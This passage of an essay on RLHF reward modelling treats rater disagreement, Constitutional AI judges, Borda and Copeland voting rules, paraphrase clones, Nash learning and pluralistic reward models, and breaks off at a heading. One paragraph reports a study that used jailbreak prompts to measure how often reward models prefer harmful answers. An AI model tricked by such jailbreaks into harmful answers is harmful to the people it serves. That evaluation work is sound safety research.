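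To test how much instruction it takes to get people to apply the same standard, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What each group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
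| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is low in the first two rows because one label was much more common than the other, so people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed about 67% of the time.

This is good evidence that designers can impose a standard on people who would otherwise use their own. But it took detailed guidelines, and the short definition had no effect. The people who received it disagreed over much the same posts as those who answered from personal feeling, which suggests that they were using their own standards too. Anthropic's workers did not have even a short definition of "harmful".

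Coyne suspects that something similar happens throughout RLHF. When instructions are vague, some raters may guess at company policy, while others apply what they take to be community standards or follow their own views. This could partly explain why agreement is often low. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The example is a little unfair, since OpenAI went on to define all three words, but the definitions still left the hardest trade-offs to the rater's "best judgment".

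Guidelines for "helpful" are also harder to write than guidelines for hate speech, which is one topic with a yes-or-no answer. People ask chatbots about debts, dogs and Python code, and no document could cover all of it. Röttger and colleagues concede that even for narrower tasks, guidelines will leave gaps where raters have to use their own judgement.

### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also keep the instructions and drop the human raters. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in 2022, using a method called Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The designers write a list of principles, the "constitution". A language model answers harmful requests, another copy criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the first copy revises it. The developers train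 a model on the revisions. That model then generates pairs of responses, and an AI judge picks the response in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. Its choices become the preference labels. Under one principle, the judge favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

This looks like extension in its purest form, since no rater's opinions get in. Coyne thinks that it is a mixture. The designers choose the principles, but the judge's grasp of "ethical" or "polite" comes from the enormous body of human writing that it learned from. The designers' standard therefore depends on how other people use the words. (Anthropic's 2026 constitution accepts this openly, and leaves ethical words to mean what they normally mean.)

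The designers don't have to choose the principles either. For their Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults, who submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The organisers identified groups with similar opinions, kept the statements with enough support within those groups, and rewrote them as principles for the judge. OpenAI has also sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

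In Coyne's terms, the judge now extends the views of a representative public, which can claim an authority that a company's own list lacks. But some of the public's statements conflict. One statement in the Anthropic project asked for AI to be accepting of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another opposed training it on the principles of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The developers had to filter out such conflicts, and He and colleagues find that several remained. Whoever filters and rewrites the statements keeps a good deal of influence over the target.

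### The instructions are words too

If raters can understand "helpful" in two ways, they can presumably do the same with "overly long" or "act on today", and any instructions that explain those phrases will contain more words that raters could read differently. Kripke's argument about rules concerns whether anything could end this regress. A defender can reply that instructions only have to settle the cases that come up, not every conceivable case. The hate speech experiment suggests that good instructions can come close to doing this. Researchers would then have to measure how far readers of the same instructions diverge.

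He and colleagues measured it for AI judges. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and turned each into a requirement that a response either meets or fails. They drew 5,000 test conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Their "reasonable interpreters" were five openly available language models. They tested all 56 principles on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of these conversations. This happened in over 85% of conversations for two principles, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

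Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard, however. Suppose each judge independently gives the more common answer 87% of the time. Any two of them agree in 77% of cases, about as often as OpenAI's unscreened raters, but all five agree only half the time. So disagreement on half the conversations is fairly ordinary. Disagreement on 85% is much worse, since five judges answering by coin toss would disagree on 94%.

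Some of the disagreement may also come from the way the researchers rewrote the principles. Anthropic had asked its judge which of two responses did *better* by some principle. The rewritten version requires every response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", even a recipe for soup. One judge could reasonably fail the recipe for not mentioning equality, while another could pass it because the principle doesn't apply. He and colleagues rightly point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a principle applies. But their figures don't show how often judges would differ when comparing two soup recipes.

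The researchers tested two remedies, both from American law. Courts have conventions for reading statutes, such as keeping to the ordinary meaning of the words or asking what problem the law was meant to solve. The researchers turned 12 of these conventions into prompts and had all five models follow the same one each time. On the five most contested principles, judging without any convention produced the most disagreement or close to it, but no convention reduced disagreement on every principle. Most helped with a principle about not making unsupported assumptions about the user. For the principle about humanity's benefit, only the convention that every word must add something to the meaning did more good than harm.

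The other remedy was to reword the principles, as a legislature might amend an unclear law. A single model judged each case 12 times, once under each convention, and the researchers had another model propose wordings that would bring the 12 verdicts together. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. (One dissenting verdict out of twelve gives about 0.41.) These are the averages over all 5,000 conversations for the best rewordings:

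| Principle | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and related rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%, a large improvement if the principles still mean the same thing. The original principle on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one only forbids responses that "promote or condone" it. The soup recipe clearly passes the new version and arguably fails the old one. Seven people compared the rewordings with the originals, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in those the researchers selected. Even so, a designer who wanted the chatbot to argue against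 cruelty would have lost that requirement.

The selected rewordings came from a method that penalised large changes to the text. Another method chose rewordings only by how well the verdicts agreed, which turned the principle about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original, safety-promoting song or rhyme. Judges should easily agree on whether a response contains a song. To reject that wording, the designers have to know what they meant by the original principle, and they can't learn that from how well the judges agree.

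## The view that the score is the result of a vote

On the voting view, preference labels are ballots, Bradley-Terry training is a way of counting them, and the reward model's target is the result of the count. Voters can elect a mayor without agreeing on what makes a good one, because the result depends on the ballots and the rule for counting them. Similarly, the sixty raters who want the long explanation and the forty who want the short plan don't have to agree on what "helpful" means for the count to produce a target.

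A theorem shows that standard reward model training comes close to holding an election among the raters, though few developers think of it that way. The theorem also identifies the rule for counting the votes.

### Borda's rule

Jean-Charles de Borda put forward the rule in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from that voter for every rival ranked lower. In RLHF the candidates are responses, and the candidate pool is the set of responses from which developers draw the pairs that raters see. A response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another response from the pool. (This is just its points divided by the most it could have earned.)

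If developers draw both responses in each pair at random from the same pool, the ideal fit ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of this theorem.

Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, s(y) for y's score, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model's predicted share is σ(s(y) − s(z)). Start by asking what happens to the average loss if you raise y's score slightly and leave the others alone. Differentiating the loss shows that it changes in proportion to

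average over z of [σ(s(y) − s(z)) − P(y, z)]

This is the predicted share minus the actual share, averaged over y's rivals. Raising y's score increases the loss if the model predicts too many wins for y and reduces it if the model predicts too few.

At the minimum no small change can help, so this quantity is zero for every response:

average over z of σ(s(y) − s(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. So the fitted model matches every response's average share exactly, though it may be wrong about particular pairs.

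Now let f(t) be the average share that the model would predict for a response with score t:

f(t) = average over z of σ(t − s(z))

A higher score raises the predicted share against every rival, so f always increases with t. And f is the same function for every response, because they all face the same pool. The previous equation says that y's Borda score equals f(s(y)). Since f only ever increases, the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher fitted score, and the other way round. That completes the proof. (If a draw produces the same response twice, count it as a tie. When all responses are equally common in the pool this doesn't affect the order, so the Borda scores below leave such ties out.)

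Ernst Zermelo published the equation about average shares in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for reward models.

The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. The order still affects the chatbot, because reinforcement learning, at its ideal optimum, multiplies a response's starting probability by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher. In a real network, the scores can't all be set independently, and they can depart from Borda's rule enough to reverse a preference that all the raters share.

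### Taking a majority vote first

Reducing each pair to a majority verdict before training looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. Every share becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average share is the fraction of its rivals that it beats, however narrowly.

The same thing happens if a single rater labels each pair, since the share of raters who prefer a response can then only be 1 or 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then respects majority verdicts and ranks first any response that beats all the others. But each "majority" may be one person, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. A network that sees thousands of similar pairs will also tend to average over their labels, which brings back something like the original shares.

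### How a paraphrase changes the winner

Borda's rule and Copeland's can disagree about the debt case. With only the long explanation X and the short plan Y in the pool, X wins 0.6 to 0.4 and its fitted score is 0.41 higher. Suppose the pool also contains Y2, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the plan, which every rater ranks just below Y. The sixty raters who prefer X rank the three responses X, Y, Y2, and the forty who prefer Y rank them Y, Y2, X.

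Sixty percent of raters still prefer X to Y, and the same share prefer X to Y2, a paraphrase of Y, so X's Borda score is 0.6. Forty percent prefer Y to X, but all raters prefer Y to Y2, so Y's score is the average, 0.7.

| Response | Borda score | Fitted score (X set to 0) | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, the short plan | 0.7 | 0.31 | 1 |
| X, the long explanation | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Y2, the paraphrase | 0.2 | −1.24 | 0 |

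The plan (Y) now scores higher than the explanation (X), although no rater has changed their mind about either. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, when 40% do. It also predicts that 78% prefer X to Y2, when 60% do. These errors cancel, so X's average is correct.

If the starting chatbot gives X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, the first pool produces a chatbot that gives users the explanation 98% of the time, while the second produces one that gives them the plan about 95% of the time.

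The scores also depend on which pairs the developers compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no set of scores fits all the shares, training finds the closest fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the developers had compared X with both versions of the plan but never the two versions with each other, a perfect fit would exist, and X would keep its lead of 0.41 over both.

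In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to argue against RLHF. In their example, three people prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, even though most of the group put blue first. Without green, blue would have won. They argue that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third, a condition voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

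A defender of Borda's rule can reply that the third option is sometimes relevant. The forty rank X last, while the sixty rank Y second, so choosing Y gives nobody their last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus response that no group strongly objects to, but they also report the classic complaint that the rule favours bland responses. I think the defence works if the third response is a real alternative, such as an offer to draft a letter to the lender.

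But Y2 is only the plan in slightly worse words, so developers learn nothing new about the forty's opinion of X from seeing them rank X below both versions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people may gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule. In the debt case, if 21 of the 60 pretended to prefer the paraphrase to the original, Y's score would fall to 0.595 and X would win again. Contractors paid by the hour probably have little reason to misreport, but users with strong views about how a chatbot should answer might.

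Changing the voting rule doesn't solve all such problems. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies a theorem by Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule must give all the power to one person if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Developers therefore have to give up at least one of these conditions or let one person decide, and "the result of the vote" isn't definite until they choose.

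### When two responses count as one

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard training lacks *robustness to approximate clones*, so adding a near-duplicate of one response can substantially change the scores of the others. This is a practical concern because language models can produce many paraphrases of the same response.

Their clones are more evenly matched than Y and Y2, because they assume that raters find near-duplicates about equally good. If raters had split evenly between Y and Y2, X would have kept its lead, by 0.6 to 0.45. Clones like these distort the result by making some comparisons count twice. Suppose Z is a reply that only gives the phone number of a debt charity, and that 60% of raters prefer X to Y, 75% prefer X to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. X leads Y by 0.675 to 0.65. Adding a second copy of Z to the pool makes Y's big win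 over Z count twice, which puts Y ahead by 0.733 to 0.70.

The proposed fix gives each response a weight and multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. It treats all possible responses as points in a space, and a response's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three responses at three corners of a square, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added right beside the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two drop only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If the two copies of Z share one response's weight in this way, X ranks first again.

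Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, romance scored highest on the original data, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. Under weighted training, the scores barely moved. The test used simulated raters and deliberately added near-duplicates, so it shows that the problem can occur. Procaccia and colleagues say they don't know how often it does.

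The fix would not fully repair the original example. With a weight of one half for X and one quarter for each version of the plan, Y still leads X by 0.575 to 0.55 (counting a response against itself as a tie). The theorem doesn't cover this case, because raters unanimously prefer Y to a response that is supposed to be its duplicate.

The fix also needs a measure of distance. Procaccia and colleagues use the straight-line distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each text. They also have to specify the whole space of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must now decide when responses are close, which is hard to do neutrally. "Call the lender tomorrow" and "call the lender at some point" may have similar embeddings. The sixty might well regard them as the same advice, but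 the forty, who want something they can use at once, would not. A developer who treats the two as duplicates has taken a position on what matters in a response, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who writes the ballot

Raters can only vote for the responses they are shown, and a language model usually writes those responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much this narrows the choice. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. Participants chose between an ordinary response from a Llama model and responses the researchers had curated to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models.

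People in every country varied widely, but the models' responses were similar. Their English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the region that the models covered. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. At least one emphasised "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, 30% of the time.

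When the researchers asked a model to write all four responses together, with the instruction to "represent diverse values", the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. They also tested whether chatbots could learn a given set of values from each kind of pool. With ordinary pools, fine-tuned chatbots beat the originals only about half the time, as expected if they had learned nothing. With the diverse pools, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. The judge was the same throughout, so the experiment isolates the effect of the pool. But that judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also chose the preferred responses, so the results don't show how people would rate these chatbots.

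Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. Anthropic-HH and PRISM, two widely used datasets, have one rater per prompt. Borda's rule uses the share of raters who prefer each response, which can't be observed for any particular pair when only one person rates each prompt.

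If every candidate in the debt case had been a long explanation, all hundred raters would have voted for a long explanation. The count would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that forty of them preferred a plan.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote doesn't record how strongly each voter feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant.

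Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and the information is worth −1 to each of them, because it is a nuisance, and 20 to each of the other users. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including it does more good than harm, even though 80% of the labels are against including it.

No method can determine average utility from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this (their Theorem 3.4) with only two responses and two equally large groups of raters. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one possible world, response B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1, which is better than A's. In another, B is worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1, which is worse than A's. In both worlds, half the raters choose B and half choose A, so a method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both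 and will be wrong in one of them.

The failure can occur even without a majority outvoting a needy minority. In another of their examples, response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility, at 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. Borda's rule still ranks B first, by 0.65 to 0.6, because 90% of raters prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

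Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pattern by showing that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across the raters' rankings of the pool. A student who desperately needs the grant can rank the information first instead of last, but the strength of their need has no further effect on the score. This isn't always bad, since a rule that counted intensity would give the most power to whoever had the most extreme preferences.

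Developers could also collect more than bare comparisons. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out which kinds of rater a population contains, and so to pursue whatever balance between them the developers want. The time a rater takes to choose may also carry information about the strength of the preference. (Another approach trains reward models that output a range of scores for each response.)

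### When majorities go round in a circle

Sometimes no response beats all the others by majority vote, although one has in every case so far. Let W be the offer to draft a letter to the lender, and divide the raters into three equal groups. One group ranks the responses X, Y, W, another ranks them Y, W, X, and the last ranks them W, X, Y. Two-thirds of the raters prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to W, and two-thirds prefer W to X. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's preferences are consistent.

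No set of scores can represent a cycle, because X would have to score above Y, Y above W, and W above X. Bradley-Terry training gives all three the same score. Any small imbalance, such as a few extra raters in one group, breaks the tie. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak enough, reinforcement learning will turn that lead into a chatbot that always gives the same response. Copeland's rule also produces a three-way tie, since each response wins one contest.

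Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose doing without scores. They train a network that takes two responses at once and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. This network can represent a cycle, and its predictions depend much less on the candidate pool, because each one concerns a particular pair. The chatbot then plays a game against a rival chatbot, in which each tries to produce the response that people would prefer. Training aims for the chatbot π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

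maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's response preferred to π′'s)

A solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the cycle above, a chatbot that always gave X would lose two-thirds of the time to a rival that always gave W. The equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. If one group of raters grows from 33.3% to 34%, the equilibrium shifts by a percentage point or two, whereas a chatbot that maximised the score would switch entirely to one response.

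Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this method approximates a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. The method therefore fixes the paraphrase problem in the debt case, since it always gives X with or without the paraphrase, but it never gives the forty the plan they prefer.

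This somewhat weakens the claim in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences by mixing responses. The paper proves that Nash learning mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others, so it preserves minority preferences only when there is a cycle. A minority facing a united majority gets nothing, whether it makes up 40% or 49% of raters.

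How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues consider raters whose rankings are random, with limits on how much more popular some responses can be than others. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1. The probability that one response beats all the others falls towards zero, and with three raters it roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples. These results apply better to a pool of similarly good paraphrases than to one with an obvious winner.

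Real judgements may be more orderly. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' opinions of AI-generated graphics, tested for cycles on nine criteria, such as typography and colour accuracy. Random rankings would have produced cycles 21.1% of the time. The designers' rate was at or below that on all nine criteria, and clearly below on four. *TASTE* concludes that designers share a weak common ordering and do not form factions. They may share such an ordering, but a lack of cycles is poor evidence against factions. If raters belong to two groups, each with its own fixed ranking, the larger group wins every contest and no cycle can occur, as in the debt case.

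Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee on average utility. Halpern and colleagues report a bound on *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained chatbot delivers. Let η measure how reliably raters pick the response they value more. When η is large, no method that gets one anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion much below η/2, and Nash learning achieves this bound. Standard training's worst case is at least about twice as bad. The guarantees get weaker as raters become more reliable, because wavering between two responses reveals how slight the difference in value is, and a rater who always picks the better one doesn't waver.

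### A ranking that no rater holds

With the paraphrase in the pool, the reward model ranks the responses Y, X, Y2. The sixty raters rank them X, Y, Y2, and the other forty rank them Y, Y2, X. The model's ranking therefore matches none of the hundred raters' rankings, nor does it match the ranking by informativeness or by usability.

The target is still definite. The raters, the pool and the rule determine which response wins, and a reward model can get this wrong, for instance by learning from an unrepresentative sample. The target also covers responses that nobody has labelled, provided there is a fact about how people would vote if asked. A new prompt needs a new pool, so the answer may change when the developers switch to a different model for generating candidates. The view does give up the idea that the scores measure something the raters were all trying to judge. Y won, but the sixty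 who voted for X weren't mistaken about anything, just as people who vote for a losing candidate aren't mistaken about who won.

This will disappoint anyone who wanted the reward model to learn what "helpful" means. A defender of the view can reply that a collective choice can be legitimate without expressing anyone's concept. A parliament may pass a budget that no member would have written, and the budget still binds everyone because the members had a fair say and accepted the procedure. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment similarly, as finding fair principles for taking account of people's different values. On this view, raters would have what Coyne calls authority.

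The voting view is a good reply to the objection that the score reflects nobody's standard, but it depends on conditions that current practice mostly fails to meet. OpenAI's forty or so contractors were not a representative sample of any population. Community Alignment comes closer, with subsets that match each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Developers also tend to end up with Borda's rule because they chose a convenient loss function, without comparing the rule with the alternatives.

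Voters also need to know that they are voting. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the user wanted, so a rater who preferred the plan might still choose the long explanation as a guess about what the user wanted. Such a label is evidence about the user, and counting it as the rater's own vote misrepresents what the rater did. Even raters who knew they were voting could object to a ballot that listed one option twice. If the sixty learned that they had lost because of a paraphrase, they could fairly complain about the procedure, whatever they thought of the plan.

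## The view that each group of raters has its own standard

When the sixty raters who want a long explanation outvote the forty who want a short plan, the forty get a chatbot that suits somebody else. Pluralists think developers shouldn't fit one score to two groups that judge by different standards. In their view, a reward model should learn one score for how informative a response is and another for how usable it is, so that the debt pair has two correct rankings, one for each standard.

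Raters can still make mistakes, but only by their own group's standard. If one of the forty picks the explanation by accident, that is a mistake, even though the same choice is right for the sixty.

There is some evidence that single scores work less well where several answers are good. For *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues had three people estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with one correct answer, but only 0.57 on prompts with several. This evidence is fairly weak, because the estimates are three people's guesses about other users. The researchers also narrowed the gap without adding a second standard. They had a language model simulate ten judgements of each training pair, then trained the reward model to score the two responses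 further apart where the simulated judges agreed. This raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers to 0.63.

### Three kinds of pluralism

In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for an AI system to serve people with different values. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) summarises them.

*Overton pluralism* means covering the range of reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions people find acceptable in public debate.) Such a chatbot would give the user with the debt both the plan and the explanation. *Steerable pluralism* means letting users or operators adjust which values the system expresses, so a user who asks for just the next step gets the plan. *Distributional pluralism* means matching the spread of preferences in a population, so the chatbot would give the explanation 60% of the time and the plan 40%.

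Distributional pluralism may need only one score, because a single score already produced this 60-40 mix in the earlier example with β = 1. However, each user then gets the right response for them only by chance. Overton pluralism needs a judgement about which answers are reasonable, which can't be made by counting labels. Steerable pluralism most clearly requires developers to separate the groups' standards.

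### Giving each response a range of scores

The smallest departure from an ordinary reward model is to give each response a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs two numbers for a response a: an average score μ(a) and a spread σ(a). The method assumes that the scores different raters would give follow a bell curve with that average and spread. Then

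P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. A wider spread pulls the prediction towards one half, so the network can reduce its loss by widening the spread for responses whose labels conflict. A second version, the categorical one, replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of possible scores and learns a probability for each.

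The researchers tested the method on disagreement whose source they knew. The raters who produced Anthropic-HH had answered two different questions, one about helpfulness and one about harm. The researchers trained a model on each set of labels, and another on both sets without telling it which question a label answered. They then calculated

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

which is the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. The remainder comes from something the network can't see.

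| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In the mean-and-variance version, the unexplained share was 11% for the helpful labels, 23% for the harmless labels, and 47% for the two combined. This is good evidence that a single scale fits each question better than it fits both together, especially since the three shares were in the same order in the categorical version.

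The 0.89 does not show that raters share one standard of helpfulness. The same labels gave 0.63 in the categorical version, so the figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Careless clicks and settled differences of opinion both count as unexplained variation. Anthropic-HH also has only one rater per prompt, so the network has no examples of two people disagreeing about the same pair and has to infer the spread from similar cases.

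Combining the questions also made an ordinary reward model prefer harmful answers more often than training on the harmless labels alone. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and checked how often the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpful labels, 3.7% on the harmless labels and 25.1% on both. The categorical version did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked responses by their average score. The rate dropped to 13.4% when the researchers ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each range (the level the model gave a response only a 1% chance of scoring below). With this ranking, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. A response that scores well on one question and terribly on the other has a low score at the bottom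 of its range, so a cautious developer can avoid it without knowing what the two questions were.

But the ranges don't show who disagrees with whom. The formula treats the deviations of the two responses as independent, which they aren't in the debt case. Even if a network correctly gave both responses a wide spread, the developers still wouldn't know that there were two camps.

The size of the spread is partly arbitrary as well. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In the debt case, the 60-40 split implies a gap of 0.36 if both spreads are 1, and a gap of 3.6 if both are 10. (r² is safe from this particular problem, because the doubling multiplies its top and bottom by the same amount.)

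Fang and colleagues address this by adding two coarse labels for individual responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its average score is 1 and its spread is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, its average is still 1 but its spread is 2. Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets with split votes. However, their coarse labels came from other reward models and AI judges, which gave each response a single score before the researchers applied the thresholds. Labels like these can set the scale, but they contain little information about how far people differ.

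### Giving each rater a score

To separate the groups of raters, a model needs information about who is judging, or a way to infer it. Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to predict how each rater would label a response. The developer then chooses a jury from the raters, and the jurors' predicted labels determine the verdict. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites jury learning as evidence that modelling individual raters can recover minority views that a majority vote loses. In the debt case, a representative jury of ten would have six members who want the explanation. A developer who thought that people with experience of debt should have more say could choose a jury on which most members want the plan.

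Latent-variable models infer a rater's type from examples. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, variational preference learning. One network takes a set of one rater's comparisons and produces a short list of numbers, z, which represents the rater's type. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so a response's score becomes s(A, z), and the Bradley-Terry formula otherwise stays the same. Nobody specifies what z should represent. If the raters who want a plan for a debt also want short answers about visas, training can reduce the loss by recording that tendency in z. Kalra and colleagues point out that developers need to know which labels came from the same rater, and that every new user has to label a fixed number of comparisons. They add that the model can suffer "posterior collapse",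 in which z has no effect and everyone gets the same scores. Developers who didn't recognise the problem might conclude that their raters agreed.

A low-rank model learns to score each response on a few components. These scores are the same for every rater, but each rater has their own weight for each component. Suppose the components in the debt case are informativeness and usability, on which the explanation scores 3 and 1 and the plan scores 1 and 3. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the explanation 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and the plan 1.4, so the model predicts a 77% chance that this rater chooses the explanation. For a rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are 1.6 and 2.4 and the chance is 31%. Training fits the components and the weights together. Once the components are fixed, only the weights have to be estimated for a new rater, and Freedman cites a study in which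 ten comparisons were enough to do this.

Freedman uses these personal reward models as a jury. A language model writes several varied responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a vote combines the rankings. The main voting rule, instant runoff, repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Freedman chose it because adding a paraphrase can't change the outcome. In the debt case, the plan and its paraphrase have forty first choices between them, so the explanation wins with sixty. Developers can add new jurors as society's values change, without retraining the components.

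Kalra and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing who gave which label. It represents each option as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected option's list from the chosen one's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user then answers some comparisons, and the directions that best predict the answers get the most weight. On simulated driving and robot tasks, the method predicted new users' preferences more accurately than variational preference learning and took fewer resources to train. Reversing a label only flips the sign of a difference, so when raters' preferences conflict, the main directions depend far more on how the options differ than on which ones people chose. Most of the information about what a person wants comes from the new user's answers. The method is a sensible way to personalise a system, but it doesn't identify groups among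 the original raters.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers who have a score for each group still have to train a chatbot. One proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, is to maximise the average score of whichever group scores lowest. Halpern and colleagues list it among the methods that use several reward models.

Suppose the explanation is worth 10 to the sixty and 4 to the forty, and the plan is worth 5 to the sixty and 9 to the forty. If the chatbot gives the explanation a fraction p of the time, the sixty get an average of 5 + 5p and the forty get 9 − 5p. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.4, where both groups get 7. Group size makes no difference, so the answer would be the same if the forty were only four.

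The answer depends on where each group's scale starts, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 5 points to both of the forty's scores changes none of their choices but raises the best p from 0.4 to 0.9. Developers would have to set a common starting point some other way, such as by asking each group which responses are barely acceptable and counting those as zero.

### What it takes to tell groups apart

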